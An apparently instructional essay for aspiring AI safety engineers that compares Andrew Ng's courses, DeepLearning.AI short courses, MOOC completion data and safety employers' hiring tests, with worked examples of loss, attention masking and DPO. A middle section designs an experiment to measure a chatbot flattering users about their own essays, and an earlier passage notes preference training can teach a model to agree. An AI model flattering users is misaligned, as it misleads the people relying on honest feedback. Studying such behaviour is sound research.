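To practise working independently, a learner who has finished a notebook can close it and solve the same kind of problem in an empty file, with new data and without the supplied tests. This could satisfy people who favour courses, because explanation and guided practice come first, as well as people who favour projects, because the learner then makes decisions without help. Research on worked examples also supports removing help once a learner can manage a task.

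For the spam filter, the learner would first find a different set of messages and check it for duplicates. She would then decide which messages to train on and which to hold back. Before training, she would write down how well a program that never flags a message would score, and decide which mistakes matter most to the person using the filter.

Next she would write her own tests. She can work out the 0.290 with a calculator and check that her function gives the same answer, then add a third message to check that it divides by the number of messages. As in the GPT-2 project, she can also check the loss at the start of training. A logistic regression whose weights are all zero gives every message a probability of 0.5, so its average loss should be −ln(0.5), or 0.693. She should also try a probability of exactly 0 for a spam message, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and her program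 may crash or return infinity.

If she gets stuck, she goes back to the notebook for that part only. Trouble loading the data is useful to discover, because the notebook had always loaded it for her. If she can't write the loss function, she probably relied on the template more than she realised.

Some people will find an empty file too big a step. They can download a fresh version of the notebook, following *How to Get a Clean Copy of an Assignment Notebook*, and fill in the gaps again without looking at the expected results or running the visible tests. This gives them practice at finding errors, though the notebook still provides the functions' names and order.

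Learners on Coursera should save their work as they go. *FAQ* warns that they lose access to the assignments a few weeks after completing the specialization and have to download each one separately. The saved notebooks may not run on a home computer with current software, as ManiR found. Writing the second version in PyTorch avoids that problem and is useful practice for safety exercises.

Learners don't need to repeat all 26 graded notebooks. The most useful ones to repeat are probably logistic regression, the deeper network that learners write in NumPy, and the transformer. Logistic regression is small enough to finish in an evening. The transformer will take much longer, and by then the learner is close to starting the GPT-2 project anyway.

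An assistant can still help. The learner might ask it to explain why the loss uses a logarithm, write the code herself, and ask for criticism once her own tests pass. When she hits an error, she should guess the cause before asking for a fix. But beginners may need more than general encouragement to reflect. In a trial with 329 students that Fan describes, those who got only prompts to think about their work were much less likely to revise it than those who got specific directions.

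Working without AI is harder than it sounds. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. A learner who wants to know what she can do alone should turn off the AI assistant in her editor before she opens the empty file.

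## What the short courses on language models add

Ng's specializations leave out much of what a safety engineer does with a language model, such as scoring its free-text answers. DeepLearning.AI covers some of this in its short courses, most of which it makes with other companies. On 29 July 2026 its catalogue, *AI Courses*, listed about 125 courses of all lengths. About a third of the entries mention agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. Many others are about searching documents or running models faster, and perhaps fifteen of the 125 are close to safety work.

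*AI Courses* defines a short course as one that teaches practical skills and "industry tools" quickly through hands-on projects. *휴먼의 'AI 학습'은 이렇게 #2*, a post on the blog of the Korean technology company SK planet, puts the usual length at about an hour. The instructor explains code in a video, and learners run the same code in a notebook built into the platform. They can also edit the code, open the supporting files and download everything.

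In the courses on attention and evaluation described below, the only test is a quiz at the end, so no autograder checks whether learners can write the code themselves. SK planet describes the short courses and their practice code as free, but *What do I get with the DeepLearning.AI Pro membership* lists labs as a paid feature, so it makes sense to try opening a notebook before paying for Pro.

### Four courses close to safety work

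Josh Starmer, who runs the statistics and machine learning YouTube channel StatQuest, teaches *Attention in Transformers* (2025). Its 11 videos last 67 minutes, and three of them come with a notebook for coding attention in PyTorch. Starmer spends almost 24 minutes on masked self-attention, which stops each token from attending to later ones and which anyone building GPT-2 has to implement correctly.

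Suppose a model at the second token of a three-token text has attention scores of 2, 1 and 3. Without a mask, softmax turns these into weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so two-thirds of the attention output comes from the token the model should be predicting. The mask replaces the third score with minus infinity, so that token's weight becomes 0 and the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

Starmer also covers the attention between encoder and decoder used in translation models, which GPT-2 doesn't have. His course has no lesson on assembling a complete model, loading published weights or training. A learner who finishes it has seen the hardest part of a transformer in code, but still has most of the GPT-2 project to do.

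*Post-training of LLMs* covers the training that turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. *AI Courses* lists three techniques but doesn't name a library. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected.

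DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each answer, it divides the probability under the model in training by the probability under the frozen copy and takes the logarithm. It subtracts the rejected answer's result from the preferred answer's, multiplies the difference by a constant β and applies the sigmoid function to get a number s between 0 and 1. The loss is −ln(s). At the start the two models are identical, so s is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the difference is ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.386. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

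A learner can run all this in a notebook without thinking about where the pairs came from. If the people who chose the preferred answers liked being agreed with, the same training would teach the model to agree. Lewis, who reviewed the course on a personal blog, similarly objected that learners using the notebooks are "going through the motions" without really being in control. Lewis still calls the course a decent foundation for people who already know how language models work.

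John Gilhuly and Aman Khan of Arize AI, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, teach *Evaluating AI Agents*. The course lasts 2 hours and 16 minutes, with 15 videos and six code examples. Learners build an agent and record each step it takes. They then check whether it chose the right tool, used it well and finished in a reasonable number of steps. Some checks are ordinary code, and others use a second language model as a grader. The course description doesn't name the software used in the labs.

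The fourth course, *Automated Testing for LLMOps*, takes 1 hour and 12 minutes and has four code examples. Rob Zuber teaches it for CircleCI, whose software tests code automatically whenever a programmer changes it. Learners write simple rule-based checks that are quick enough to run after every change, and slower checks, graded by a language model, to run before a release. They mainly test for hallucination, in which a model makes things up, and automate the checks with CircleCI's tools.

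Such tests catch only the failures somebody anticipated, and safety researchers often want to find the others. DeepLearning.AI has a separate course, *Red Teaming LLM Applications*, on looking for weaknesses in an application. But both courses teach ways to make a company's product reliable enough to release. A safety researcher might use the same methods to find out why a model misbehaves, or whether it would still misbehave in an untested setting.

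### When the partner sells the tool

CircleCI has an interest in developers learning to test language models with its service. In its January 2024 press release, it made the promotional claim that the course gave developers the "first-ever framework for automating LLM evaluations". Learners can run tests after every change with any similar service, but learning CircleCI's settings is useful mainly to its customers.

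Other courses depend even more heavily on a product. In one, three Cerebras employees teach how to build applications that run on the company's chip, and another uses files stored with the company Box. The attention course depends much less on a product, because StatQuest sells teaching and PyTorch is free.

Product courses also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, *AI Courses* still included a course on prompting OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and one in which learners fine-tune Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. The Llama 2 course remains more useful because it teaches reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also applies to newer models.

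### From a supplied grader to a measure of flattery

Someone who has finished *Evaluating AI Agents* can run a grader, and could use it to test whether a chatbot flatters people about their own writing. The grader will sort a hundred replies into "flattering" and "honest" within minutes, but to get a meaningful percentage, she has to design the rest of the experiment herself.

She needs a definition the grader can apply. "Too much praise" is vague, because some essays deserve praise. She decides to use only essays with a serious flaw, and to count a reply as flattering if it says the essay is ready to hand in and doesn't mention the flaw.

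For test items, she writes 100 short essays, each with one flaw, such as a conclusion that contradicts the evidence. She could also get 100 replies by sending ten essays ten times each, but the replies to any one essay would probably be very similar, so she would learn less about essays in general. Gilhuly and Khan have learners take their test examples from recorded runs of an agent, which are a good source of realistic requests but wouldn't give her essays with flaws she already knows.

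In her first run, the user says "I wrote this" and asks whether the essay is ready. The grader marks 60 of the 100 replies as flattering. The standard error of a proportion p from n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). Her standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 50% to 70%. She would need 400 essays to halve the error.

Some of the 60% may reflect flaws the chatbot missed rather than flattery. As a control, she sends the same essays again, with the user now saying that a stranger wrote them. The grader marks 45 of these replies as flattering. The chatbot has no author to please here, so it probably missed those flaws or is lenient with everyone. Only the 15-point difference suggests that it treats users' own work more gently.

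She also needs an error estimate for that difference. Because each essay appears in both runs, she can compare the replies in pairs.

| | Flattering when a stranger wrote it | Honest when a stranger wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering when the user wrote it | 40 | 20 |
| Honest when the user wrote it | 5 | 35 |

The difference comes from the 25 essays whose results changed, which split 20 to 5. The other 75 had the same result both times. The standard error is √(20 + 5 − (20 − 5)²/100)/100, or about 4.8 points, so the 95% range for the difference is roughly 6 to 24 points. Ignoring the pairing would have given her a standard error of 7.0 points and a range of 1 to 29.

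All these numbers depend on the grader, so she has to check it. She reads another set of replies without looking at the grader's marks, and labels 50 as flattering and 50 as honest. The grader catches 45 of the 50 flattering replies (90%), but also flags 10 of the 50 honest ones (20%). If the true rate of flattery is t, the grader should flag a fraction 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t) of replies. Setting this equal to 0.60 gives a true rate of 57%, and setting it equal to 0.45 gives 36%. The real difference would then be about 21 points, rather than the 15 she first measured.

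But this correction works only if the grader has the same error rates in both runs. The chatbot may be warmer when it is talking to the author, and the grader could count warmth as approval. Suppose the grader still catches 90% of flattering replies in both runs, but wrongly flags 40% of honest replies to authors and 15% of honest replies about strangers' essays. If 40% of the replies in each run were flattering, the grader would flag the 60% and 45% she saw, and its errors would account for the entire difference. So she has to check a sample from each run separately.

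Gilhuly and Khan cover part of this work. They discuss when to use a human grader, teach learners to write detailed instructions for a language model grader, and have them compare versions of an agent in structured experiments. But the lesson on improving the grader lasts four minutes, and the outline has no lesson on control conditions or error estimates. These omissions are understandable in a two-hour course, since ARENA's participants wanted more guidance on baselines and statistical significance even after a whole week on evaluations.

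### Longer courses in PyTorch and on language models

DeepLearning.AI also has longer courses for people put off by the Deep Learning Specialization's image networks and TensorFlow. Laurence Moroney's PyTorch certificate covers building, optimising and deploying models. Sharon Zhou's course on post-training covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including how to use them to make language models safer and more reliable. Both were still in the catalogue in July 2026.

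*AI Courses* also lists *Generative AI with Large Language Models*, which introduces the transformer and then covers training, tuning and running a model. Zhou's *Transformers in Practice* aims to help learners reason about how models behave and debug real problems. In *Build and Train an LLM with JAX*, learners train a language model with 20 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from scratch. This course is the closest to the GPT-2 project, but it uses JAX, a third software library, so someone preparing for ARENA would still have to learn PyTorch.

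These courses address most of the complaint about old material. They also make it easier to leave the specialization partway through. A learner could take the first two courses, which together last about 47 hours and use little TensorFlow, and then switch to Moroney's certificate. She would skip the long course on image networks and most of the material on recurrent networks. If she also took Ng's seven-hour third course, she would still get his advice on diagnosing errors.

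The newer courses still leave learners without safety researchers to work with. Zhou's course is the most relevant to their work, but learning to make a model safer with an established method is different from finding out whether the method worked. A learner would still need a question like the one about flattery, and ideally someone to tell her that the grader might be scoring warmth as approval.

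### Starting a project or putting one off

DeepLearning.AI argues that its courses get people building immediately. *DeepLearning.AI Membership* contrasts them with academic courses ("theory without practice") and YouTube tutorials ("instruction without depth"). The second comparison is a little awkward because Starmer became known through YouTube.

There is a good case for taking a short course just before a project. The three courses above with published lengths take about four and a half hours in total, so a learner loses little if one turns out to be useless. Lewis wanted an introduction to post-training without working through dense papers, and came away with a better idea of which topics to explore further. An engineer who has never used a language model as a grader could spend an evening on the evaluation course and start writing her own grader the next day.

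The argument against the short courses is that running code that already works feels like progress. By the end of the evaluation course, the learner has an agent, a record of its steps and a set of scores, but Gilhuly and Khan have made most of the difficult decisions for her. She can then get the same feeling from another course, and DeepLearning.AI adds new material every week. One learner quoted in *DeepLearning.AI Membership* has completed more than 15 of its certifications but also reports delivering over 300 projects, so collecting certificates doesn't have to replace practical work. The risk is greater for someone who hasn't started a project yet.

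A short course can be useful or a distraction, depending on when the learner takes it. Someone whose own GPT-2 reaches an impossibly low loss can watch Starmer's lessons on masking, then check whether her code blocks later tokens. Without a model to fix, she would probably follow the same 24 minutes of lessons easily but have trouble writing the mask a month later.

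## What the hours cost and what selectors look for

The two specializations take about 224 hours, 94 for machine learning and roughly 130 for deep learning, or about 22 weeks at 10 hours a week. A learner therefore risks much more time on them than on a short course that takes an evening. Whether the time is well spent depends on how long the rest of the route takes and what the people who choose trainees and employees want to see.

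### The sum in hours

The Stanford student's guide allows at least 100 to 200 hours for each of its seven levels, or 700 to 1,400 hours in total. The table compares four ways of using Ng's courses with that total.

| What the learner takes | Hours | Weeks at 10 hours a week | Share of 700 to 1,400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both specializations | 224 | 22 | 16 to 32% |
| Deep Learning Specialization only | 130 | 13 | 9 to 19% |
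| Its first three courses | 54 | 5 | 4 to 8% |
| Its first course | 25 | 2.5 | 2 to 4% |

Machine learning and deep learning are two of the seven levels, so the student spends a total of 200 to 400 hours on them. The two specializations together would take more than 200 hours, before the student started any of the projects in those levels.

The student's total is probably too low, though. Level six involves reimplementing at least five papers in 100 to 200 hours, or 20 to 40 hours each. In 2022, DeepMind's safety researchers allowed "a few hundred hours" to reproduce a typical paper. The student wants only each paper's main contribution, which is less work. But if five papers took 200 hours each, level six would take 1,000 hours and the whole route 1,600 to 2,200. The two specializations would make up 10 to 14% of that total.

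By DeepMind's figure, someone who can already do a replication might finish one in 224 hours instead of taking the courses. But DeepMind was describing people it would probably interview, and a learner who still needs Ng to explain overfitting would take much longer.

Someone who stops after the first deep learning course has 199 hours left for other things. *Building a transformer from scratch* suggests 5 to 10 hours for the attention mechanism, 5 for a text classifier, and 5 to 10 each for a small BERT (a transformer that reads text rather than generating it) and a small GPT, for a total of 20 to 35 hours. The two people who did the project already knew PyTorch, and the one who wrote it up isn't sure the times are good benchmarks. A beginner who needed three times as long would spend 60 to 105 hours and still have about 95 to 140 left for a first replication.

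Skipping lessons saves less time than it seems to, because people have to learn some of the material later. The podcast listener who copied Ziegler's preparation spent about 180 hours on missing prerequisites. That is nearly as long as both specializations take, although the listener could choose topics that the project needed.

### How many people finish

All these sums assume that the learner finishes, and most people who sign up for a large online course don't. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, examined every massive open online course (MOOC) that Harvard and MIT ran on edX from its start in 2012 to May 2018. Of the 12.67 million registrations, 52% came from people who never opened the course. Completion rates had not improved meaningfully in six years among participants in general, those who said they intended to finish, or those who had paid for a certificate.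 Even among paying learners, completion stayed relatively low.

The completion rate depends heavily on who is counted. Reich (2014) surveyed students as they began nine Harvard courses and then checked who earned a certificate. On average, 6% of all registrants did, compared with 22% of those who had said they were aiming for one. Among those aiming for one, the rate ranged from 9% in a course on ancient Greek heroes to 36% in one on health and society. It was 15% in a course on analysing genomic data, probably the closest of the nine to Ng's subject. About a quarter of registrants answered the survey, and they were keener than the rest, so even these figures may be too high.

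Ng's original course shows the same effect. By Huang and colleagues' counts, fewer than 9% of registrants submitted work for every assignment, compared with 40% of those who submitted at least one, although everyone received the same teaching.

A low completion rate is therefore poor evidence that a course teaches badly. Many people register to look around, because for a long time registering was the only way to see the material on most platforms. Others learn what they came for and leave. A learner who takes the first two deep learning courses and then switches to a PyTorch course has followed a sensible plan, but she counts as not having completed the specialization. To judge the teaching, researchers would have to test what people knew when they left.

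Reich's 22% is still discouraging for someone planning her own study time. Half of the students who intended to finish had stopped by 35% of the way through the course. If people taking both specializations stopped at the same rate, half would have stopped by about week eight of the 22, before finishing the first series. A long series also has more points at which to stop. If four out of five learners finish each course they begin, only 17% are left after eight courses (0.8⁸).

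These figures are old and come from another platform, so they don't apply directly to Coursera in 2026. People who get past Coursera's free preview have usually paid or applied for aid, and they are probably more committed than Harvard's registrants were.

Attempts to raise completion have been disappointing. *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (Harvard Gazette, 2020) reports that researchers tried five kinds of pre-course survey on a quarter of a million edX students from 2016 to 2019, including one that helped students plan their studies. An earlier study of 60,000 students had found that long-term planning raised completion by as much as 29 percent among committed students who were fluent in English. The researchers expected medium to large effects in the larger study but didn't find them. Writing a study plan takes a few minutes and is worth doing, but it may not be enough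 to get a learner through 22 weeks.

*Following Through on Intention*, a conference poster from April 2026 on 2,757 learners, found that people with a specific goal were significantly more likely than others to complete a course, and got higher grades. Those who mainly wanted knowledge were the least likely to finish. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wants a job in AI safety, though people who would have finished anyway may be more likely to have a goal.

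None of this counts in favour of projects unless people finish projects more often than courses. Abandoned projects are much harder to count, because nobody registers to start one. Rahtz finished his replication and wrote about it, but people who give up partway through seldom publish an account.

### The older hiring tests

In 2021 and 2022, people at three safety employers suggested rough tests that applicants could give themselves. Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, set the hardest in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), asking whether the reader could write a new feature for a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. DeepMind's test was whether applicants could reproduce a paper in a few hundred hours. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* quotes both tests. It also quotes a staff member at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit,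 who thought that anyone able to implement a transformer in PyTorch "should probably already be speaking to Redwood".

Redwood's test takes the least time. By the estimates above, the attention mechanism and a small GPT would together take someone who knows PyTorch 10 to 20 hours. A graduate of the Deep Learning Specialization would have to learn PyTorch first, then work without Ng's template.

The specializations offer much less preparation for Jones's test, because Ng's exercises are short, separate functions and most of the test's difficulty is in working on a very large program that other people wrote. Jones liked the test because it resembled his colleagues' daily work on projects of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines. One commenter also pointed out that a candidate has to know a library well before finding anything in it worth fixing.

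But Rogers-Smith warned that Jones's test described someone Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in the first week, so people who failed it might still become that good. Replying to comments on *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Jones confirmed that the test was for engineers to apply to themselves and wasn't Anthropic's interview. He also asked engineers he met what they thought about AI and the future, and hoped for a nuanced answer, which machine learning courses don't prepare people to give.

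None of the three tests mentions a course or specifies how a candidate should learn enough to pass. A software developer who knew almost no machine learning asked Jones how far away he was. Jones guessed that someone who knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need a few months of full-time work before machine learning stopped being their main obstacle. Three months at 40 hours a week is about 520 hours, and the two specializations together would fill less than half of that.

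80,000 Hours was still quoting the DeepMind and Anthropic tests in August 2026, four to five years after they appeared. A learner can still use them to gauge her skills if she works without an AI assistant. They are now weaker evidence for an employer because assistants can do much of the coding.

### What employers ask for now

In recent adverts, selectors rely less on any single achievement and more on watching applicants work. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, described its selection process in *Research Engineer*, an advert online in March 2026. Applicants take a 72-minute programming assessment, have two interviews with technical staff, and then do a paid work trial of up to a week. Submitting a course certificate isn't one of the stages. A copy of *Research Engineer* on the job board Simplify also lists publications or open-source contributions, and basic linear algebra,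 calculus, probability and statistics.

According to its careers page in June 2026, Redwood Research looks for a deep interest in AI safety, strong communication and collaboration, and, for technical roles, experience with machine learning and software engineering. A certificate might support a claim of experience, but a hiring manager would presumably want to hear what the applicant had built. Google DeepMind's safety team also wanted machine learning engineering experience when it recruited for work on the internal workings of models in *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied*.

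ARENA selects people for training rather than a job, and it also uses a coding test and interviews. Like FAR.AI, it assesses the skills applicants show during selection, so a self-taught programmer and a Coursera graduate start on equal terms.

The skills in demand may be moving further from what Ng teaches. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that building safety features into Gemini, the company's main model, means dealing with hundreds of constraints, where a change in one place has unpredictable effects elsewhere. He therefore sees more demand for software engineering relative to machine learning research, though he thinks conceptual ability and research taste still matter. This is one person's view of one company, but it agrees with what Jones wrote about Anthropic years earlier.

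AI assistants give employers another reason to watch candidates work. Some people in Shen and Tamkin's pilot used AI despite being told not to, so an employer can't assume that an unsupervised test or a finished repository shows unaided skill. A work trial is harder to fake, because the candidate has to explain her choices to colleagues and respond when a result looks wrong. If the employer allows AI assistants, the trial also shows whether she notices their mistakes.

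80,000 Hours advises people who replicate papers to prove they did the work by putting the code online or blogging about their progress. For applicants, a record of wrong turns is probably better proof now than finished code. A reader learns more about Rahtz from his account of debugging than they would from his finished program.

### A weak signal and useful knowledge

Employers can have good reason to ignore a certificate even when the course taught its holder a great deal. Suppose 100 people apply for a research engineering job and 20 of them could do it well. Twelve of those 20 have Ng's certificate, and so do 32 of the other 80. Of the 44 certificate holders, 12 are suitable, or 27%, compared with 20% of all applicants, so the employer learns very little from the certificate. A coding test that passes 16 of the 20 suitable applicants and 8 of the others is far more informative, because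 16 of the 24 who pass, or 67%, are suitable.

Suppose that the 12 suitable certificate holders had never trained a network before they took the course, and couldn't have done the job without it. The employer's numbers would be the same, and she would still be right to rely on the coding test, so her lack of interest in the certificate is no evidence about the value of the lessons.

In *Grit and Intention* (2018), Wang and Baker found that grit (roughly, persistence) and the intention to complete a MOOC independently predicted whether people completed it, and did so about equally well. A certificate might therefore be evidence to an employer of persistence, whatever the course was about. Research engineers need persistence, but completing a difficult replication demonstrates both persistence and engineering skill.

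Courses carry some weight with academics. Rogers-Smith advises people emailing potential supervisors about research internships to mention relevant courses and "definitely" any paper replications. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice about approaching professors. In both cases the course is one line in an email that should also show the applicant's code and some familiarity with the supervisor's papers.

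In its 2025 report on learners, Coursera claims that 91% had a positive career outcome after completing a course and 46% reported a salary increase. These figures leave out everyone who gave up, and many employed people get a pay rise in any given year without taking a course. The figures also cover all kinds of careers, so they don't show what safety employers think of the courses.

The work engineers do once hired is better evidence of the value of what the courses teach. Jones wrote that some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks looking at learning curves and trying variants of a network's design. That work uses ideas from the second and third deep learning courses, such as diagnosing overfitting.

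A stronger argument against the courses is that several employers have been willing to teach machine learning to good programmers. Someone at Anthropic told Rogers-Smith's readers that a long history of writing code was the hard part, and "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that". FAR.AI encourages applications from strong software engineers who are new to machine learning. If programming is the scarcer skill, a weak programmer might gain more by spending the 224 hours writing software, and a strong one might be able to apply before taking any course.

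That willingness has limits. Redwood asks on its page for experience in both fields, and an employer willing to train an excellent engineer may not train an average one. A person who can't yet train a simple network will also find it hard to tell whether she enjoys the work, which is useful to know before applying.

A learner who has finished the first three deep learning courses needs another 73 hours, on image networks and sequences, to complete the series and earn the certificate. She may want some of that material, particularly the week on transformers. If she is continuing only for the certificate, she could probably build a small GPT in PyTorch and write up what went wrong in the same time.
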